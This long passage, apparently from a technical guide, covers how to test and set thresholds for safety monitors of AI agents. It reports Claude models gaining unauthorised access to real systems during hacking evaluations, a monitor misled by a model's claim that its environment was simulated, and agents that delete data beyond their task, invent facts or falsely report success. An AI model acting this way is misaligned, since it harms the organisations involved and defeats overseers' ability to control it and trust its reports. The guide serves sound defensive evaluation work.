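| Harm spread over accounts | Twenty accounts each export 500 customer records | Activity across all the accounts |
| Borrowed authority | A coordinating agent tells a subagent to delete storage that the user never mentioned | The person's original request |

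People cause many of the same harms as agents. But when someone deletes the wrong branch, they do it in their own terminal, so a chat filter has no message to score.

Borrowed authority is easy to miss because the subagent receives the coordinating agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction at the handoff, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice. A test set should include each such case both as the filter at the handoff would receive it and as the filter inside the subagent would.

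Test cases that spread harm over several steps need careful labels. *Unsafer in Many Turns* turns single harmful tasks into sequences of several turns. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) includes runs in which a harmless look through a repository, or an old permission, matters only when the agent later runs a command. If a team labels every step of such a run as harmful, it will reward a filter for blocking routine actions. For a filter that judges single actions, the early steps should count as safe, and only the step that completes the harm should count as a possible miss.

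### A monitoring gap found after the fact

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were taking hacking tests in an outside partner's environment. According to their prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic had turned off its usual cyber safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do.

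According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company already monitored its internal coding agents after the fact and some high-risk evaluations in real time. For most evaluations, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. Anthropic says its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

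Six of those runs involved unauthorised access. A random 10% sample of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. The reviewing model would still have had to detect the unauthorised access.

The July search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

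Anthropic's main monitoring response was a new real-time classifier for models that aggressively probe or try to escape their test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In September, Anthropic reported that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But the company built them in response to the incidents, so this is close to testing a classifier on its own training data, and is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next unexpected failure.

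The results for monitors that Anthropic had not built for this failure are more informative. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three of the original incidents, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompt describes a hacking exercise. When they scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the models reached the public internet. They would have prevented the harm by stopping the authorised test, so high recall on these transcripts is not evidence that they can distinguish authorised testing from harm.

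Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated that description as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Running the same test cases with and without the model's reasoning would have exposed this weakness.

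Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning that explained away signs of the real internet. A team should therefore label what the agent did separately from why it did it. A blocking filter needs the label for what the agent did, which can stay the same when the explanation changes.

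### Incident logs and hazard analysis

Cases from an incident log are real but scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for testing auto mode, because each required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harm that nobody noticed is missing. Synthetic cases are easier to collect but can give a different result. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The two sets contain different harms, so the gap doesn't measure how much easier synthetic cases are to catch.

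Hazard analysis starts from what an agent can do, so it can cover a tool before anything has gone wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering in which analysts ask whether each control action could lead to harm if it doesn't happen, if it does, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies similar questions to an engineer's control over a model's permissions. One hazard is leaving the model with more permissions than its task requires, and another is changing them only after the task is over.

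The same questions work for an agent's own tool calls. For an agent that can write to a database, they might produce these cases:

| Question | Test case |
|---|---|
| Action missing | The agent changes a table's structure without making the required backup |
| Action harmful in itself | The agent empties a live table during a test |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes old records before checking that the copy succeeded |
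| Wrong duration | The agent opens temporary write access and leaves it open after the task |

Asking the four questions about 15 tools at three permission levels gives 180 starting points. But analysts list only what they can imagine, and they don't record how often each case occurs, so recall on 180 equally weighted cases doesn't estimate recall in use. Filters that check tool calls can also miss harms caused by a missing action, because there is no call to flag. A filter can catch the missing backup only by checking the next step against the earlier ones.

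### Mutating harmless runs

Editing one step of a harmless run gives a test case with an exact label, and the original run serves as a harmless comparison. Chen and colleagues made this systematic for TraceSafe. For each step and each type of risk, their procedure first checks whether the edit would make sense there, for instance whether the tool has no use for a password. Fixed code then makes the edit, and a language model supplies at most the inserted content. To create a guessed parameter, it removes a required value from the user's request and puts an invented one in the tool call.

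The method's main bias is that editing a step leaves the rest of the run unchanged. A real agent usually makes failed attempts and searches for alternatives before taking a bad step, while an edited step may have no such lead-up. A filter could then score well by detecting the inconsistency rather than the harm. Making harmless edits of the same size in other runs is a useful control, because a filter that also flags those is reacting to the editing.

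In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mutated whole tasks instead and had real agents carry them out. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk and the only copy of the production credentials. The team varied the wording, the files, the distractions, the traps and how clearly the prompt set limits. They kept a task only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted overeager one, which left 500 tasks.

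This work showed that stating the agent's limits in the prompt can bias any test set. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of 76 tasks when the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when it didn't. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.9% and 15.8%. Stating the limits also helps a filter that reads the prompt, but real users rarely list them. The size of the effect depends on the tasks. For GLM-4.6, it shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the other features varied too.

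The agent's software also affects how many test cases a team gets. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the 500 tasks in Claude Code, with its permission checks disabled, but in only 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. That gives nearly 140 harmful runs from Claude Code and about five from OpenHands, so a test set that pools them would mostly measure how well the filter handles Claude Code.

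### Simulated runs and red-teaming

Simulation can produce long harmful runs without risk to real systems. After the incidents, Anthropic had an automated auditor create hacking exercises whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These rates can't be used to estimate how often bad behaviour occurs in real use, because the auditor tries to bring it out and nobody knows how often agents meet impossible tasks. The content of the runs is biased too. In every harmful run, the model treated some part of the situation as fake, and it was right. The transcripts therefore contain many remarks about simulation that an ordinary coding agent would have no reason to make. Replaying the worst runs with these remarks removed would show whether a filter depends on them. Anthropic also notes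 that messages from simulated people can read as if a model wrote them.

Red-teaming is best at finding ways past a filter, because red-teamers adapt to the filter's verdicts. For the same reason, red-teaming cases overrepresent disguise and persistence. An overeager agent doesn't disguise a deletion, so a filter that has learned to detect disguise may let the deletion through. The test set should include red-teaming cases, but a team should score them separately from cases of accidental harm.

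### HINTBench and failures without an attacker

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, built a benchmark for runs in which nobody has bad intentions. The user's request is harmless, the tools work as defined, and no one has planted anything in the data. The benchmark has 596 runs, which average 24 steps, and it sorts failures by the constraint that the agent broke:

| Constraint | Example of a failure |
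|---|---|
| Goal | The user asks for a comparison of hotels, and the agent books one |
| Capability | The agent tries to edit a document with read-only access |
| Fact | An address lookup fails, and the agent invents the address |
| Procedure | The agent sends a payment without confirming the recipient and amount |
| State | An email fails to send, and the agent reports that it went out |

Wang and colleagues generated most of the runs from 30 hand-made settings. They started with safe runs, inserted one to three failures and rewrote the rest to fit, which avoids the sudden break of a single edited step. The set excludes ordinary bugs without serious consequences. Counts for the 536 synthetic runs follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores:

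| Monitor | Risky runs flagged, of 400 | Safe runs flagged, of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 350 (88%) | 33 (24%) |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 383 (96%) | 126 (93%) |
| ShieldAgent | 322 (81%) | 101 (74%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42 (11%) | 12 (9%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 5 (1%) | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 1 (0.3%) | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged risky and safe runs at almost the same rate. The two guards built for agents, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, flagged most runs of both kinds. All the guard models used their standard prompts, so a prompt that explained the five constraints might improve their results.

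Even Sonnet 4.6 did much worse when it had to judge a run in progress. Wang and colleagues cut each risky run just after its first risky action and mixed these with 400 openings from safe runs. Sonnet's recall dropped from 88% to 40%, and its false positive rate was 6.5%. Much of its success on complete runs therefore depended on later steps, which a filter does not have when it must decide whether to block an action.

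Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs for the benchmark, and the team kept only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the borderline cases on which a filter is most likely to fail, so the benchmark is probably easier than real work in this respect.

### Pairs that differ only in permission

A filter can do well on many agent benchmarks by learning that deletions and payments are suspicious. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, removed this shortcut by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence of authorisation. Each of their 50 scenarios has four versions, two authorised and two forbidden. For a command that empties the live invoice table, four versions could look like this:

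| Evidence supplied with the command | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The database's owner has approved emptying this table today | Allow |
| The owner has handed the decision to the user, who has approved it | Allow |
| The owner has approved emptying the staging copy only | Block |
| The owner approved it yesterday and withdrew the approval this morning | Block |

A filter that considers only the command must give all four cases the same verdict, so it gets exactly half of them right. In the test set of 160 cases, Qwen3Guard with its usual content policy allowed all 80 authorised operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard got all 160 right. However, gpt-oss-safeguard made mistakes when the permissions were more complicated. In a second test, with 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, it refused 174 of 767 authorised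 requests.

Pairs also reveal when a filter blocks operations because it is malfunctioning. In one set-up, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to give its verdict in a structured report. All 80 forbidden operations were blocked, giving perfect measured recall, but only 22 of those blocks were actual refusals. The other 58 happened because the software could not read the report. Only 10 of the 80 authorised operations went through. Forcing the output into a valid format raised that number to 71 and still let no forbidden operation through. A team should count unreadable verdicts separately, because fixing the format later may remove blocks that were counted towards recall.

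Jing and colleagues put all the evidence next to the request. In a long run, the permission for an action may appear hundreds of steps earlier, or only in another agent's history. Placing the same evidence at different distances from the action would extend the test to these cases.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

No catalogue of harms is complete, so filters are worth testing on kinds of harm that their developers left out. Published guard models are hard to test this way because their training data may already include those harms. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guards on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the guards on seven kinds of failure that the training set excludes: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception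 about tool use, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

With its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard based on Google's Gemma 2 9B model caught 90.8% of familiar harmful conversations but an average of 38.8% across the seven new kinds. It caught 0.6% and 2.8% of the two kinds of tool deception and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then joined the guard to detectors that measure how unusual an input is. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Another uses Mahalanobis distance. If $h$ is the guard's internal representation of a conversation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of that representation over safe training conversations, the distance is

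$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

so a deviation counts for more in directions where safe conversations vary little. The combined monitor adds a weighted unfamiliarity score to the guard's own score. The weight is the largest one that doesn't lower recall on familiar harm.

| Monitor | Average recall on new kinds of harm | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0% |
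| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The gain of up to seven points is modest, and it is smallest where monitors for agents most need improvement. The best recall among the four monitors was 2.7% and 8.5% on the two kinds of tool deception, and 1.8% on insecure code. Perplexity works poorly on tool calls because only a few tokens in a long conversation are unusual, and averaging over all the tokens obscures them.

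The Swahili column shows that unfamiliar text can be harmless. The distance detector flagged nearly all of these safe, machine-translated conversations because the training set contained nothing similar. A detector built on human chat would probably flag an agent's first week of JSON and shell commands for the same reason. Missing a harmful command is just as possible. The destructive command in the billing example may look entirely familiar, and the detector measures only how far the text is from past data, while the harm depends on which database the command reaches and who allowed it.

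Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the detector's reference data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. Agent traffic is more varied than a single new language, so it will need more samples, and someone has to confirm that each one is harmless before the detector treats it as normal. That review is also a good source of test cases, because reviewers see inputs that the earlier data did not cover.

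More varied training data was not a dependable substitute. When Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven new kinds of harm and tested them on the seventh, the variety clearly helped with some kinds, such as hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most. A team that retrains a filter on its new cases can run the same check by leaving out one kind of harm at a time, such as credential searches, and testing the filter on it.

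## Measuring error rates on agent traffic and setting the threshold

Constructed test cases can measure recall on the harms they represent. Only the agent's own traffic can show how often the filter raises false alarms, how rare harm is, and whether the filter misses harms nobody thought to test. Until the team has measured these on agent traffic, it can use reweighted results from human traffic as a provisional figure. To measure them, the team runs the filter silently, fixes the unit and the labelling rules, labels a sample, estimates the false-alarm and miss rates, sets the threshold, and confirms the result on fresh data. The team fixes the rules before labelling because people who know the filter's scores tend to settle doubtful cases in the filter's favour.

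### Running the filter silently

During a shadow deployment, the filter can't stop anything, so existing protections such as permission prompts stay on. For every action, the team stores the exact input, the score, the filter's version, whether the software shortened the input, and identifiers for the run and the parent agent. Storing only flagged actions would leave out the filter's misses and any other actions that a lower threshold would flag.

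Silent running is necessary even when the team has set the threshold carefully on other data. The filter described earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.038% of production traffic. An older filter with the same setting refused 0.073%, so a correction factor learned from one would have been wrong for the other. A filter can also flag a larger share of real traffic than of the data used to set its threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model it was protecting.

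False positive rates can change much more between prose and tool outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. Their false positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. One popular detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs and 67% of τ-bench's.

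Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to have many on τ-bench too (a rank correlation of 0.67), so a short silent trial can rule out detectors that raise too many. Detection rates were much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.28 that could be due to chance. One detector caught 72% of the injections in AgentDojo but 15% of those in τ-bench, both at a 1% false positive rate. High recall on someone else's agent is therefore weak evidence of high recall on yours.

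As in a replay, the actions after a run's first flag might not have happened if the filter had been active, so the team should analyse them separately.

### Fixing the unit and the labelling rules

If the filter will block actions, the team needs error rates both per action and per session, because a user loses the whole session when an action is blocked. The labelling rules should state what information labellers may consider. A fair rule for a blocking filter is to judge an action on what was knowable just before it ran. Under that rule, a command to empty a live table is harmful even if the table happened to be empty already.

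A written severity scale helps labellers use the same cut-off. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tested three models as graders of 1,094 agent trajectories, each scored from 1 to 10. Removing the description of what each score meant increased the average error by 0.084 points but barely changed how the models ranked the trajectories. Scoring errors matter even when the ranking is right if a 6 counts as harmless and a 7 as harmful. The effect was small, however, and human labellers may differ from models.

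A team with a sandbox can label planted instructions with almost no judgement. Liu ran each benchmark's correct tool calls twice, once in a clean environment and once with an attack planted in the data, and labelled an output as injected if the two versions differed. Searching for the attack's text would have missed some cases because AgentDojo changes the line breaks. This method doesn't work for overeager actions, because they involve no planted text to detect.

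People will disagree about those, and the usual agreement figure hides it when harm is rare. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 actions. Each calls ten harmful, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of all actions, yet on only five of the fifteen that either of them called harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.99 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx 0.49$$

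where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the filter flagged all five agreed cases and three of the ten disputed ones, its recall would be 100% on the first group and 53% on all fifteen. Discarding the disputed cases would leave only the flattering figure. A third person should settle them, and the record should give recall both with and without them. When many disputes concern the same question, such as whether "clean up" covers a shared server, the policy has a gap. The team should fix the rule and relabel every case it affects.

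### Labels written by a model

A model judge can label far more cases than people can, and a team can correct for its errors if it knows how often they occur. Let $q_1$ be the share of harmful cases that the judge calls harmful and $q_0$ the share of harmless cases that it calls harmless. The label-shift formula, with the judge in place of the filter, then gives the true harmful share $\theta$ from the share $p$ that the judge calls harmful:

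$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's results for its error rates, estimated from cases that people have labelled. Suppose a judge calls 15% of a filter's flags harmful, and we estimate from the labelled cases that it correctly identifies 90% of harmful cases ($q_1$) and 95% of harmless ones ($q_0$). The filter's corrected precision is $(0.15 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 - 1)$, or 11.8%.

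*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a judge with rates of 60% and 70%, the denominator is 0.3, so an error of one point in $p$ changes the corrected estimate by more than three points. The paper also notes that a judge's error rates on one model's output apply to another's only if the judge errs equally often on both. A team should check this after an agent upgrade.

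Even an excellent judge can't accurately count very rare harmful actions. Among a million unflagged actions of which 17 are harmful, a judge that is right about 99.9% of harmless actions would wrongly call about 1,000 of them harmful. The correction can't fix this because a tiny error in the 99.9% estimate would change the corrected count by more than 17. Base rates estimated from flags have the same problem. Model labels therefore work best on flagged actions, where harm is more common. In unflagged traffic, people can use a judge to choose which actions to read.

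The judge should also differ from the filter. If both use the same underlying model or prompt, they may make the same mistakes, which will then count as correct verdicts. Apollo Research acknowledges a related problem in its own test. The models that produced its reference scores used a severity scale that only some of the graders had, so graders without it were bound to look worse.

### How many cases each rate needs

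The false positive rate takes little work to measure. Nearly all actions in a random sample of agent traffic are harmless, so people need to read only the actions the filter flagged. If it flagged 40 harmless actions out of 10,000, its false positive rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.29% to 0.54%.

Recall requires harmful cases, and a perfect score on a few of them means little. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

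$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. Showing that a filter misses less than 1% of some kind of harm takes about 300 cases without a single miss. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, as *First time seeing a rare event* explains, and further misses raise it again:

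| Misses seen | Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases needed to show under 1% | Cases needed to show under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 95 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 125 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 210 |

The team has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it adds cases after each miss until the bound looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

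The rule also assumes independent cases, and generated test sets often contain many versions of one idea. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one public attack set all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so they built a replacement with 850 different requests. For groups of $k$ related cases whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

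$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If a test set has 30 scenarios in ten versions each, and results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the filter misses none of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 5.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would give.

To get that bound for each kind of harm, the team needs 300 cases of each. Pooling different kinds of harm can hide a complete failure on one of them, since a filter that misses all 30 credential searches in a set of 600 cases can still have 95% recall. Evaluations often summarise a jailbreak detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks of a particular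 type when the threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. They recommend reporting recall for each type of attack at a stated false positive rate.

### Finding misses in live traffic

Anthropic published a recall of about 83% and a false positive rate of about 0.4% for auto mode on real actions. At those rates, a filter checking a million agent actions, 100 of them harmful, would flag 83 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 2%, or one harmful action in every 49 alarms. The team could find those 83 by reading the alarms, but the other 17 would be among the 995,917 unflagged actions.

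A random sample of unflagged actions will probably miss the harmful ones. Even if one unflagged action in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 harmful actions on average, and about three such samples in four would contain none. If the team found none, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions, or nearly 1,000, could still be harmful by the rule of three. The filter's recall could then be anywhere from 8% to 100%. At a rate of one in 10,000, the team would have to label three million unflagged actions to expect 300 harmful ones.

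Stratified sampling directs the labelling to where misses are more likely. The team scores the unflagged actions with a second monitor, divides them into groups (strata) by that score, and labels a random sample from each group. If group $j$ has $N_j$ actions, of which people label $n_j$ and find $h_j$ harmful, and $C$ is the number of harmful actions that the filter flagged, then

$$\hat{M} = \sum_j N_j \frac{h_j}{n_j}, \qquad \widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C + \hat{M}}$$

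where $\hat{M}$ is the estimated number of misses. Each harmful action found in a group stands for $N_j/n_j$ actions. In this example, people label 4,000 unflagged actions:

| Second monitor's score | Unflagged actions | Labelled | Harmful | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Below 0.5 | 983,917 | 1,000 | 0 | 984 | 0 |

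The estimated recall is 83 / (83 + 17), or 83%. A simple random sample of 4,000 unflagged actions would have contained 0.07 harmful ones on average.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes this method for moderation of online comments, points out that a poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide every label. (The recall formula has a small bias of its own, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains, because it is a ratio of estimates.)

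The bottom group remains a serious weakness. If labellers had found one harmful action there, it would have counted as 984, and the estimated recall would have dropped from 83% to 8%. Mislabelling one harmless action as harmful would have the same effect, so a second person should check every harmful label in that group. Even though labellers found none, the group could still contain almost 3,000 harmful actions by the rule of three.

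Constructed cases can help narrow this range. The team takes about 100 harmful cases that the filter missed and runs them through the second monitor. If all of them score above 0.5, at most about 3% of such harm should fall in the bottom group. The estimate of 17 misses would then change very little, but only for harms that resemble the constructed cases. The estimate would still leave out any kind of harm that neither monitor can detect.

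For that reason, the second monitor should make different mistakes from the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the scores of a separate classifier and a probe on the guarded model's internal activations than between the scores of two separate classifiers. A team without access to the model's internals could use a different kind of classifier, a set of rules, or a model with a different prompt.

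The savings vary widely. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling 60 passages from each of ten strata, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. A finer method also samples high-scoring cases within each stratum more often and gives them proportionally less weight in the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested it on six datasets, estimating overall error rates instead of recall. For a digit classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels gave as precise an estimate as about 900 random ones. For credit defaults, where 19% of cases had errors, the gain was only 1.4-fold. Selecting by score without strata was slightly worse than random sampling on one medical dataset, so a team should test the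 method on labelled data before relying on it.

### From actions to sessions

If each harmless action has the same chance $f$ of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one in $k$ actions is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

| Actions in the session | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 55% |
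| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

Fewer sessions have false alarms if the alarms cluster. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions has 0.8 false alarms on average. If they came in bursts of eight, about 10% of sessions would have any. The share could be as low as 0.4%, if the filter flagged every action in a few sessions and none elsewhere, or as high as 80%, if no session had more than one false alarm. Clustering therefore spares most users but can make the agent useless for a few, such as everyone working on one project.

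Liu's results show how the clustering of false alarms can differ between filters. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and PIGuard flagged 29.5%. Tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, so if flags were independent, either filter would flag at least one output in up to about 71% of tasks. ProtectAI v2 did so in 69.1% of tasks and PIGuard in 59.8%. The intervals overlap because there were only 97 tasks, so part of that gap may be chance.

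Counting the affected sessions directly is safer. *AgentForesight* (2026) did this for models that check a run step by step for signs that the task will fail. GPT-4.1 raised a false alarm in 86% of the sound runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43%, compared with 2.4% for a small model trained for the job. These models were predicting task failure rather than harm, but false alarms accumulate in the same way for a safety monitor that judges every step.

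A team can also set the threshold by session, by recording the highest score in each harmless session and picking the threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. About 1% of harmless sessions will then have at least one false alarm, whether or not the alarms cluster, as long as future sessions resemble the recorded ones. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a more formal method that tests the scores as they arrive and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole trajectory.

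Misses also cluster within a session, because a filter that misreads the user's permission once will probably misread it again. If a filter misses 17% of harmful actions, it could miss all three harmful actions in a session close to 17% of the time. The rate would be 0.5% only if the misses were independent.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold depends on the cost of a miss, $c_m$, and the cost of a false alarm, $c_f$. With $H$ harmful and $S$ harmless actions, the expected cost is

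$$c_m H (1-r) + c_f S f$$

where recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$ both change with the threshold. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a week, 100 of them harmful. A miss costs $2,000 on average, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, which costs $5. The silent trial and the harmful test cases give these rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total | Review hours |
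|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 2% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1,674 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | 841 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 0.4% | $34,000 | $20,000 | $54,000 | 340 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | $80,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 | 88 |

Of the four thresholds, 0.7 costs the least. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch seven more harmful actions, saving $14,000, but would add 6,000 false alarms, which cost $30,000. If a miss cost $20,000, 0.3 would be the best threshold. It would also be the best if there were 1,000 harmful actions a week, so a team that is unsure of the base rate should repeat the calculation for several values. If a blocked action also spoils the user's task, a false alarm costs well over the reviewer's $5.

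Harms also range from a deleted scratch file to a lost customer database, so a single average severity describes them poorly. The team can set a lower threshold for tools that reach live systems and a higher one for the rest, as long as it measures both error rates for each group.

Reviewers' time may rule out the cheapest option. A team with 100 hours a week can't review 340 hours of alarms, and it won't achieve 83% recall if most alarms go unread. It can raise the threshold to 0.9 and accept 60% recall, or have a second filter check the alarms first, which requires measuring the two filters' error rates together. It can also look for a filter that finds more harm for the same review time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) made this comparison for detectors of agents that wrongly report success. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many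 of these cases as the best model judge for the same amount of human review.

Sometimes no threshold works. AgentDojo's password tool returns the harmless message "Password updated.", and PIGuard gives that output the maximum score of 1.00, so a threshold high enough to let it through would disable the detector. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from agent monitors and found that between 39% and 58% were false, depending on the monitor and dataset. True and false alarms were mixed throughout the range of scores. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to move likely false alarms to the front of the review queue. With only 5% of the alarms reviewed, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method they tested, but every alarm stayed in force until someone reviewed it.

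A threshold is also more reliable when it is set using more harmless examples. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms depends on only the two or three highest scores among 200 examples, but on about the 100 highest among 10,000.

### Confirming the result on held-out data

A threshold chosen because it did well on one dataset will usually do slightly worse on another. The final test therefore needs harmless traffic and harmful cases that nobody used to train the filter, write its prompt or choose the threshold. All actions from one run, and all versions of one scenario, belong together in either the test data or the development data.

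Holding out individual cases is too lenient a test of generalisation if other cases from the same source stay in the training data. PIGuard's training data contained many of the attacks from the training half of BIPIA, a benchmark of injected instructions, but none from its test half. In Liu's tests at a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections from both halves together and 95.1% from the unseen half alone. It caught 2.1% on AgentDojo, which has a different format and different authors.

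Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation measures how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar datasets. The evaluator trains the classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. When Fomin did this with classifiers built on four language models, the AUROC was 8 to 16.5 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the false positive rate was 0.4% on one unfamiliar set of harmless instructions and 17.4% on an unfamiliar set of business emails. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training samples, failed to close the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

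A team that buys its filter can't retrain it, but the team can still leave out datasets when setting the threshold. With traffic from five projects, it sets the threshold on four, measures the false positive rate on the fifth, and repeats this until each project has been left out once. If the five rates range from 0.2% to 3%, the rate for a sixth project could easily fall anywhere in that range, and an average of 0.9% would be a poor prediction of it. Fomin cautions that this method understates the problem when the datasets were made in similar ways, so five projects by the same developers are a weaker test than five from different departments.

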